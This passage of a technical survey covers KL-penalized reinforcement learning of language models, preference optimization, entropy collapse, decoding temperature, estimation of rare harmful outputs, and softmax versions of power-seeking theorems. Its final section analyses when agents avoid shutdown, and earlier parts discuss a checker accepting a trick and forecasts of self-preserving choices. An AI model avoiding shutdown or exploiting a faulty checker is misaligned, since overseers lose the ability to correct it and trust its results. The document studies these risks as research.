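Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels r(y), so all the good responses become equally likely. In the two-method example, if each method is treated as a single response, the unusual method's reward would increase by T ln 15. In the experiment with "1" and "2", many MARA runs produced the two answers almost equally often.

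On a creative-writing task, MARA scored 1.45 on a separate reward model, or 1.60 with the reversed penalty, compared with 1.32 and 1.28 for two standard methods. The gains in diversity were less clear. MARA's sets of answers contained an average of 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds, compared with 4.0 and 3.9 for the standard methods, with standard errors of about 0.25.

Giving every good response equal probability is also a strange target for long texts. Far more correct solutions are oddly worded than well worded, so the model would usually produce an oddly worded one. In practice, this effect is limited because MARA can only adjust the rewards of responses that the model already produces.

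*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more. Training then moves the outcome probabilities toward being proportional to reward.

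### Learning directly from preferences

The formula for the optimum can also be read backwards. If p is optimal, then R(y) equals T ln(p(y)/r(y)) plus a constant, so a policy implies a reward function. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability q that people prefer y to y′ is 1/(1 + exp(R(y′) − R(y))). The reward gap is then ln(q/(1 − q)), and the optimal policy satisfies

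p(y)/p(y′) = (r(y)/r(y′)) × (q/(1 − q))^(1/T).

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when q is 1, the implied reward gap is infinite, so the optimal policy never gives the losing response, whatever the temperature. At T = 10, for example, a preference of 99.9% only doubles the odds of the winning response, but a preference of 100% makes them infinite.

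Unanimous preferences are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer one response, three judges will all choose it 51% of the time, and a pair judged only once always looks unanimous. In an experiment with three actions and one comparison per pair, DPO gave the winner all the probability at every temperature tested. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training with a reward model avoids this because the reward model fits the data imperfectly, which keeps its rewards finite so that the KL penalty still has an effect.

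Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the average preference probability as the reward without converting it to log-odds, so the reward can't exceed 1. With two responses, a uniform reference and a unanimous preference, the IPO policy chooses the preferred response 51% of the time at T = 10, 62% at T = 1 and 99.3% at T = 0.1. The temperature therefore again controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

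IPO's training loss fixes only the odds between responses that people have compared, an objection raised in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023). In an appendix example by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the data never include a third response, so the loss is the same whatever probability that response gets, and the policy can drift arbitrarily far from the reference. The choice of comparisons matters even with full coverage, because IPO scores a response by how often it beats the others in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for the optimum that separates the effect of this choice from that of the reference.

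### When reward errors have heavy tails

Infinite reward gaps came from a preference model, but errors in a reward model can cause a related failure if very large errors aren't rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as true quality plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x.

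The constant Z is the average of exp(R/T) under the reference. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, Z is infinite at every temperature, so the penalized objective has no upper limit and no optimal policy exists. Some policies then earn a very large average reward while barely departing from the reference.

For example, suppose the original model's reward exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x², which gives an average of 2. The probability of a reward above a million is then 10⁻¹². A new policy could raise that probability to one in 10,000 while keeping relative probabilities the same among the responses above a million and among the rest. Its average reward would be about 202, with a KL divergence of only 0.0017 from the original model. If the extreme rewards are all errors, the true quality of the responses has hardly changed, since 9,999 in 10,000 are drawn as before.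 Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

The result is much better when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the optimal policy grows without bound as T goes to zero. For instance, if both follow a standard normal distribution under the reference, average quality and average error are both 1/T under the optimal policy, so half of the measured gain is real. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

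They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. The larger reward model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model were approximately normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards raised the score only from 0.33 to 2.24. The sequences it found were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence (units based on natural logarithms) and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The theorem therefore describes a failure that could occur with future reward functions more than one observed in these models.

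Later work has changed both the penalty and the reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the squares of probability ratios. In the example above, the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000, while the KL divergence is 0.0017. Training on checked answers removes heavy tails because the reward has only two values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.0017 can raise the average reward by at most about 0.03.

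A bounded reward can still be wrong, as when a faulty checker accepts a trick. Suppose the original model uses the trick in 1% of its responses to a problem. If it solves the problem without the trick half the time, the trick makes up 2% of responses in the zero-temperature limit. If it does so only 0.1% of the time, the trick makes up 91%.

### Dropping the penalty

Developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, have often removed the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty and argues that such a model has to move far from the original anyway. The system gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It builds on GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

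Without a penalty, the temperature in the objective is exactly zero, and any mixture of correct responses is optimal. The model's final behavior then depends on the training procedure. One idealized procedure samples from the current model, keeps the correct responses, and refits the model to them. If the refit is exact, a single round gives the original model restricted to correct responses, which is also the zero-temperature limit of the penalized problem.

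In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that real reinforcement learning has a similar bias. They prove in a simplified setting that it converges to the solution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, even without a penalty. In their experiments, language models trained by GRPO with no penalty kept nearly all their earlier abilities as they improved at mathematics, science questions or tool use, while models that learned from supplied answers lost much more.

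A small image task allowed a comparison between reinforcement learning and the exact KL-minimal solution. A network had to classify a pictured digit as even or odd, and any digit label of the right parity counted as correct. Reinforcement learning preserved the network's skill at a second task better than training on arbitrary correct labels did. Training on labels drawn from the exact solution preserved that skill better still, so reinforcement learning had moved toward that solution without fully reaching it.

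The theory also implies that the limiting policy can stay close to the original language model. If the original model succeeds with probability q, the limiting policy has a divergence of ln(1/q) from it. At a success rate of 1%, that is 4.6 nats for the entire response, or less than 0.005 nats per token for a 1,000-token response.

### Entropy collapse

A shift this small would normally leave the randomness of the model's token choices almost unchanged, but measurements show a large drop. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven models from four families with a KL coefficient of zero. Within the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Entropy then kept falling toward zero.

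Cui and colleagues fitted the curve R = −a·exp(H) + b to performance R and entropy H, which implies a performance ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. They conclude that models trained without any intervention trade entropy for performance.

The trade between entropy and accuracy is avoidable. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. The model's accuracy on a competition exam kept rising and passed that of the model trained without the bonus. Without the bonus, entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off. The curve that Cui and colleagues found therefore describes a particular way of training, and the exact theory does not imply that correct answers require low entropy.

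The size of a fixed bonus is hard to choose because, as Jin and colleagues note, a small coefficient has no effect while a large one makes entropy rise rapidly. In their runs, coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced both the collapse and the model's overconfidence, while −0.001 made both worse.

Some of the collapse comes from the update rule. GRPO and similar methods limit how much one update can raise a token's probability, usually to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 0.01 can then reach only 0.012, while one at 0.9 has no effective limit. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28, which kept entropy from collapsing, and Jin and colleagues found that the same change increased entropy in their runs. *UloRL* (2025) instead attributes the collapse to continued training on tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty in correct responses. Leaving these tokens out raised entropy.

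Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to tokens that are both likely and better than average, because reinforcing them concentrates the distribution further. They restrict updates on the tokens where this effect is strongest. One version applies a KL penalty only to those tokens. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for the method, this version kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did. The average score of a 32-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 52.2.

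### Whether correct responses keep their odds

The exact theory's clearest prediction for checked answers is that correct responses keep their original odds. Ordinary gradient training breaks this rule even with no sampling noise. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and the policy is a softmax over these scores. Following the gradient of expected reward raises the score of y at a rate of

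p(y)(R(y) − average reward).

Of two equally correct responses, the more common one gains faster. Treating each method in the earlier problem as a single response gives:

| Accuracy | Unusual method's share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 32% (start) | 6.25% |
| 57% | 3.9% |
| 84% | 2.1% |
| 95% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

The rare response's share goes to zero if training continues, although the exact limit keeps it at 6.25%. A KL penalty would eventually restore the original odds, but its restoring force is proportional to both T and the response's current probability. The force is therefore very weak once a response has become rare, which may be why penalties of up to 0.03 failed to keep both "1" and "2" in use.

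Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, tested what happens to alternative solutions in the Countdown game, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. A computer can list every solution, so they could measure coverage, the share of all solutions that appeared in 320 attempts at each problem:

| Training run | Accuracy per attempt | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
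| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

Coverage fell by 67% in one run and 43% in the other. If the odds between solutions had stayed fixed, it should have risen, because more of the 320 attempts were correct.

Most of the change came at the start of the solution. In the GRPO run, the entropy of the first number and operation among correct solutions fell from 1.585 to 0.760 nats. The exact limit allows some change in these openings, since it gives more probability to those from which the original model succeeds more often, but it would leave the odds between complete solutions unchanged.

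The model could still produce the solutions it had stopped using. For rarely used openings in the PPO run, the late model completed a solution of the required kind 1.8% of the time unaided and 21.2% of the time when given the first number and operation. Blending some of its later layers with weights from step 50 raised coverage by 37% without reducing accuracy.

Training can reinforce only the responses it samples, so a response that the original model hardly ever gives is harder to learn. In the one-in-a-million example, the exact optimum at T = 0.005 gives the best kind of response 99.8% of the time. But at the original probability, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 sampled responses would contain such a response. Even with a 2% success rate, 85% of groups of eight contain no correct response, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response earns the same reward. Aphale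 and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found that this lack of correct samples can reverse the ranking of starting models. As they gave one coding model more supervised training before reinforcement learning, the highest success rate within ten attempts that it later reached fell from 81% to 48%.

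## Sampling text from a language model at low and zero temperature

The temperature T in KL-penalized training controls how strongly the model is penalized for departing from the original model. A second temperature, τ, applies when the finished model generates text. At each step, the program raises the probability of every possible next token to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At τ = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. At τ = 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

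Lowering τ sharpens every difference in probability, including those unrelated to reward, whereas training at a lower T sharpens only differences in reward. In the earlier problem with a standard and an unusual method, the standard one stayed 15 times as likely at every training temperature because both methods earned the same reward. If the model picks its method with a single token, generating text at τ = 0.5 squares those odds to 225 to 1.

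### Greedy text is not the most probable text

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely tokens can follow A, but only one can follow B. Greedy decoding takes A and ends with a text of probability 0.06, although the most probable text starts with B and has probability 0.4.

Raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power α, and rescaling only once, avoids this problem. At α = 2, each of the ten texts that start with A gets a weight of 0.06² = 0.0036, or 0.036 in total, and the one text that starts with B gets 0.16, so B has a probability of 82%. Squaring the token probabilities instead gives A a weight of 0.36 and B a weight of 0.16, so B has a probability of 31%.

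| Power α | Token temperature τ = 1/α | B, sharpening each token | B, sharpening whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16% | 99.5% |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 100% |

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that token-level sampling and sharpening whole texts differ in general. Token-level sampling divides a text's sharpened probability by the product of the rescaling factors at each step, so the methods agree only if this product is the same for every text. At α = 2, the product is 0.52 × 0.1 = 0.052 for texts that start with A and 0.52 for the one that starts with B. Relative to the B text, each A text therefore gets ten times the weight it would get from sharpening whole texts.

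Sharpening whole texts is the same as planning with an entropy bonus, where the reward is the log-probability of the text and the temperature is 1/α. The weight of a next token is its probability raised to the power α, multiplied by the sum of its continuations' probabilities, each raised to the power α. That sum is 0.1 after A and 1 after B. A token with more continuations has a lower soft value because their probabilities have a fixed total, whereas a door with more buttons had a higher soft value in the two-door problem because each button gave the full reward.

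### When the most probable text is empty

The most probable text can be useless. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed an exact search for translation models. Adding a token to a text can only lower its probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German and compared it with greedy decoding and with beam search, which keeps the ten best partial translations at each step. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation:

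| Method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty. With a larger model, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8% of sentences. Requiring translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence didn't remove the bias toward short translations, because many of the most probable translations were then only slightly longer than the minimum.

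This can happen even to a model that almost never produces an empty text. Suppose the model stops immediately with probability 0.001. Otherwise it writes 20 tokens, each time choosing between one option with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The most probable full-length text has a probability of about 0.7²⁰, or 0.0008, so the empty text is the most probable. Greedy decoding never produces it, because stopping is the least likely first step. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts raises the empty text's probability from 0.1% to 5% at α = 2 and 56% at α = 4.

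### Loops at low temperature

Under greedy decoding, reasoning models sometimes repeat the same passage until they reach their length limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school competition, generating 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token string appeared in it at least 20 times.

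Every model looped at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more. Among models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher, the model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in only 4%. A perfect copy would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the problem to imperfect learning.

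One of their explanations involves a step that is hard to learn. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student can't tell which of five possible steps is right, it fits the teacher's outputs best by giving each a probability of 14%. Restating the fact then becomes the most probable single action, although the teacher usually makes progress. If every choice except the right step leads back to the same point, the student needs about 7 attempts on average at τ = 1 and about 50 at τ = 0.2, while at τ = 0 it restates the fact forever. Small networks trained on a graph puzzle with these proportions looped at low temperatures.

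Near-ties can also cause loops. If several steps are almost equally good, small learning errors determine which one greedy decoding takes, and the same errors tend to recur at similar points. Once a passage has appeared several times, the model also assigns a higher probability to repeating it. A higher temperature makes loops much rarer, but the smaller models still wrote longer responses than their teacher, because it doesn't correct their learning errors.

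### Sampling from the power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sharpening the distribution over whole texts as a substitute for reinforcement learning. Adding up the sharpened probabilities of all possible texts is infeasible, so they used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. It picks a random position in the text, rewrites everything after it, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on the two versions' sharpened probabilities and on how likely the rewriting step was to propose each one. With more rewrites, the distribution of the results gets closer to the sharpened distribution. Karan and Du used α = 4 and ten rewrites for each block of 192 tokens, which required generating about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

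Karan and Du's method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 49.8% to 70.6%, compared with 74.0% after reinforcement learning on similar problems. On programming problems, which the reinforcement learning had not covered, their method scored 62.2%, compared with 56.1% for reinforcement learning. In tests with a related model, the method also kept the original model's diversity. Given many attempts at each problem, it solved as many problems as the original model did.

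Faster versions followed in early 2026. *Scalable Power Sampling* replaces the rewriting with estimates from sampled continuations. *Power-SMC* keeps a population of weighted partial texts and repeatedly copies those with high weights. It matched or exceeded the accuracy of Metropolis-Hastings at up to 17.6 times the speed.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that none of these samplers gets close to the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computing. At high α, Metropolis-Hastings in effect accepts a rewrite only if it is more probable, so it just climbs toward likelier texts. In a run of the weighted method with 64 partial texts, a handful soon carried nearly all the weight, and the final texts came from only six different beginnings. A much cruder method did about as well. It writes 16 texts in parallel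 at τ = 0.25 and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. The two papers' results for Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics problems are:

| Method | Karan and Du | Talwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 39.0% |
| Token temperature 0.25 | 62.8% | 63.1% |
| Metropolis-Hastings | 70.6% | not tested |
| Weighted population | not tested | 70.6% |
| Copying the most probable texts | not tested | 70.0% |

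In both papers, simply lowering the token temperature produced more than half of the gain.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly. If the reward is the model's own log-probability and the reference is the original model, the optimum of KL-penalized training is the original distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/T. Training Qwen2.5-7B toward α = 4 led to useless, overly short responses, as the empty-text example suggests. Karan and Du's responses had been slightly longer than ordinary ones (679 tokens against 600 for a related model), which fits the view that their sampler was still far from its target. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B did not collapse. Its accuracy rose to 78.4%, from 75.4% with a low token temperature, and it gained about six points on science questions. A third model did worse with this training than with the weighted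 population.

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes how sharpening can interfere with majority voting, where a program samples many solutions and reports the most common answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to one question by two derivations with probability 0.26 each, and a wrong answer by one derivation with probability 0.48. On a second question, it reaches the right answer by one derivation with probability 0.6, and wrong answers by ten derivations with probability 0.04 each. Squaring the probabilities raises average accuracy from 56% to 66%. But accuracy on the first question falls from 52% to 37%, so majority voting goes from answering both questions correctly to answering only the second correctly.

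### What a zero-temperature test misses

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a request with probability p each time. In N independent queries, at least one harmful answer appears with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1 in 10,000:

| Sampled queries | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain, with about 100 expected |

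Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time a request is repeated. If that answer is harmless, the measured risk is zero, whatever the probability p that a sampled answer is harmful. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) makes this point formally. A greedy test can also overstate the risk. If one harmful opening has probability 0.4 and twenty harmless ones have probability 0.03 each, the greedy answer is always harmful, but sampled answers are harmful only 40% of the time.

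Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the difference on 313 harmful requests written without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at τ = 1:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
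|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and the last column is sensitive to its mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, these errors alone would mark 63% of the requests. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for its answers. A similar gap appears in tests for memorized text, where *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that greedy decoding systematically undercounts the passages a model can reproduce.

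Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also developed an estimate that needs fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, equals the original model's probability of a harmful answer in expectation, provided the altered model can produce every answer the original can. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful answer 95% of the time.

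### Forecasting rare behaviors from small samples

A deployed model also receives many different requests, some far more likely than others to produce the behavior. If request i produces it with probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), and the few requests with the highest probabilities often account for much of that chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a much smaller test to estimate the highest of these probabilities in a large deployment.

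Let Q(n) be the value such that only one request in n has a probability above it. Under an assumption from the statistics of extremes, −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. Between the two, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, Q(10,000) is about 0.2%, Q(100,000) is 1.7% and Q(1,000,000) is 6.5%. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten requests with the highest probabilities in the test.

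The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any request in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

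Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions under different instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The forecasts assume that future requests resemble those in the test, which would not hold if users adapted to the model's refusals. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains a model so that small samples give more accurate forecasts of its worst cases.

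### Whether token scores are values

A softmax agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A language model also uses the softmax function, to turn its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, but this alone doesn't make serious mistakes rare. Any policy p that gives every action positive probability is a softmax policy for the values v(a) = T ln p(a), since exp(v(a)/T) = p(a). This is true even of a policy that takes the worst action 99% of the time. Calling a model a softmax maximizer is therefore informative only if its scores track some value that one can measure independently of its choices.

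Suppose a model makes a mistake 1% of the time when the mistake causes a loss of 1, so the expected loss is 0.01. If the model's scores are values, doubling the loss from the mistake squares the odds against it, from 99 to 1 to about 9,800 to 1, and the expected loss falls to about 0.0002. If the model makes the mistake because of something it never learned, the probability stays at 1% and the expected loss doubles to 0.02.

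*Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that token scores are values. It treats a model trained to predict text as a softmax policy at temperature 1 and derives the rewards that would make this policy optimal. The reward for a token is its score minus the soft value of the text that follows. Adding these rewards over a complete text cancels the soft values and leaves the text's log-probability plus a constant. The model therefore maximizes the log-probability it assigns to its own text, plus an entropy bonus, which is again true of any policy. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a related result assumes near-optimal training text. Without such an assumption, the recovered rewards needn't reflect anything that people value.

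The strongest evidence in favour comes from choices with known payoffs. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their average return and risk, and to answer in one token. For the seven models with public weights, they read the scores directly. A formula that values return and penalizes risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the score gaps. All twelve models respected dominance, preferring an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings were almost always consistent. The models differed greatly in precision. One extra unit of value multiplied the odds of choosing an investment by 4.4 for Gemma 4 but only 1.04 for the smaller Llama model.

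The same experiments show how the scores differ from values. The close fit appeared only after Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders of the options to remove position effects. When the two investments were identical, most models strongly favored one position, although a softmax over values would give each a probability of one half. Adding a third, clearly worse investment also changed the odds between the original two, which can't happen if each option has a fixed value.

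Other studies find softmax-like behavior in simple choices. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a model guessed which of two boxes a colored ball came from, and its choices fitted a logit function of the probability given by Bayes' rule. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) tested four models on 144 games with two players and two actions each. The models' choices followed the difference in expected payoff between the two actions against a random opponent, and three of the models responded to this difference about twice as strongly as people do.

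A good fit of this kind doesn't establish that the gap causes the choice. Ferraz and colleagues could tell from every model's internal activations which action the payoffs favored. But once they controlled for the actual payoffs, the strength of this signal predicted choices in only one model. An earlier version of that model, not yet trained to follow instructions, made almost the same choices but didn't show this link. A fitted precision λ also depends on the payoffs the researcher assumes. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) discloses that one of its estimates used a bonus for bluffing that the actual game didn't include.

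Direct tests of the effect of stakes give less support to the idea that a model's scores are values. If they were, multiplying all payoffs by ten would make choices much sharper, and the language of the instructions wouldn't matter. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), the interaction between model and language explained 17% of the variation in behavior, more than the size of the payoffs did on its own. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) also asked models how much a person would pay for various items and for exchanges between them, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

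*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work better when an outcome they prefer is at stake. Zhou and Ackerman had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different groups, and fitted a utility to each outcome. These utilities predicted 94.4% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won a competition. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the text written for the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

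The models could do better work on these tasks, because directly asking them to make an effort produced the preferred text 76.8% of the time. Consequences also had some effect. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, judges preferred the resulting text over one written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Utilities fitted to a model's choices between outcomes thus predicted its other choices of the same kind, but not the quality of its work when those outcomes depended on it.

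## Three safety results about optimal agents, restated for softmax agents

Some of the best-known arguments in AI safety rest on theorems about agents that maximize exactly. Three of these theorems concern whether an agent would avoid shutdown, whether a robot would let a person switch it off, and what an agent's choices reveal about its goals. Each has a counterpart at positive temperature, sometimes with a different conclusion. The counterparts assume that choices follow values, which is only partly true of language models.

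### Why most goals favor keeping options open

An agent that has been switched off can't pursue its goal, so agents with very different goals might all avoid shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into theorems about Markov decision processes. It measures a state's power by the value an optimal agent could obtain from that state, averaged over many reward functions. An action seeks power if it leads to states with more power.

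The theorems concern "most" reward functions, in a particular sense. Reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way gives a set of reward functions. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every such set, it is true for at least as many functions as its reverse is.

The main theorem is about agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. Suppose swapping some states would place one set of long-run outcomes inside another, larger set. If these outcomes share no states with any others that could be uniquely optimal, then for most reward functions the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal outcome. Such agents therefore tend not to end up in any one particular state where they could stay forever. Shutdown is such a state, and agents can't leave it, so they tend to avoid entering it. A separate theorem covers every discount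 factor but requires a stricter symmetry between the options that follow each action.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with Pac-Man. A ghost kills the player if he goes left, and he can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and death is best in two of them. In each of those two, swapping the utility of death with that of a fruit makes survival best. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if one set of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller set, at least n times as many reassignments of utility favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

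The proof needs only a "retargetable" decision rule, not an exact maximizer. A rule is retargetable if, whenever it favors the smaller set, enough reassignments of the utilities make it favor the larger one. Agents that minimize utility, agents that accept any outcome above a threshold, and softmax agents all meet this condition. At T = 1, a softmax agent with the utilities above survives with probability at least 0.993 in four of the six cases and with probability 0.007 in the other two.

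### Choosing an outcome and choosing each step

Turner and Tadepalli's softmax agent chooses directly among outcomes and always reaches the one it chooses. Suppose one branch leads to a single outcome, shutdown, and another leads to three. One of the four outcomes, picked uniformly at random, has reward 1, and the others have reward 0. By symmetry, the agent chooses each outcome with probability 1/4 on average over the rewards, so it takes the larger branch 3/4 of the time at every temperature. The same is true of any reward distribution that stays the same when outcomes are swapped.

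This 3/4 has different causes at the two extremes. At T = 0, the agent goes to the prize, which is usually in the larger branch. At a very high temperature, the agent ignores the prize and is more likely to enter the larger branch only because it has more outcomes.

An agent that applies softmax at each step doesn't get this second advantage. It first chooses between two branches, so at a high temperature it takes each of them half the time. The table assumes that the agent's values are its expected rewards under its own noisy policy. In the last column, the agent must decline shutdown ten times in a row before it can reach the three other outcomes:

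| T | Avoids shutdown, choosing among outcomes | Avoids shutdown, one decision | Avoids shutdown, ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit at zero | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 74.6% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 72.7% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 65.1% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 75% | 54.7% | 0.15% |
| very large | 75% | 50% | 0.1% |

With ten decisions, the agent has ten chances to shut itself down by mistake. It also anticipates its later mistakes, which makes continuing less valuable and early mistakes more likely. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli distinguish the two kinds of randomness by comparing one to turning a steering wheel at random and the other to driving to a randomly chosen destination.

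The count of reward functions favoring each branch can also reverse. This can happen when rewards of 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0 replace the single prize and the agent makes one decision between the branches. An exact maximizer prefers the larger branch unless shutdown gives 1, so it prefers that branch in three of the four cases. At T = 0.5, a step-by-step softmax agent prefers shutdown in the three cases where shutdown gives more than 0, because it might choose the 0 by mistake in the larger branch, while shutdown gives a guaranteed reward. At T = 0.1, such mistakes are rare enough that the agent again prefers the larger branch in three cases.

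Turner and Tadepalli expect that if a sequence of decision rules approaches one with a power-seeking tendency, the tendency will, under mild conditions, appear before the limit. It does in this example, but how low the temperature must be depends on how close the top rewards are. At any positive temperature, the top rewards can be so close together that the count still favors shutdown.

### Do the theorems apply to trained agents?

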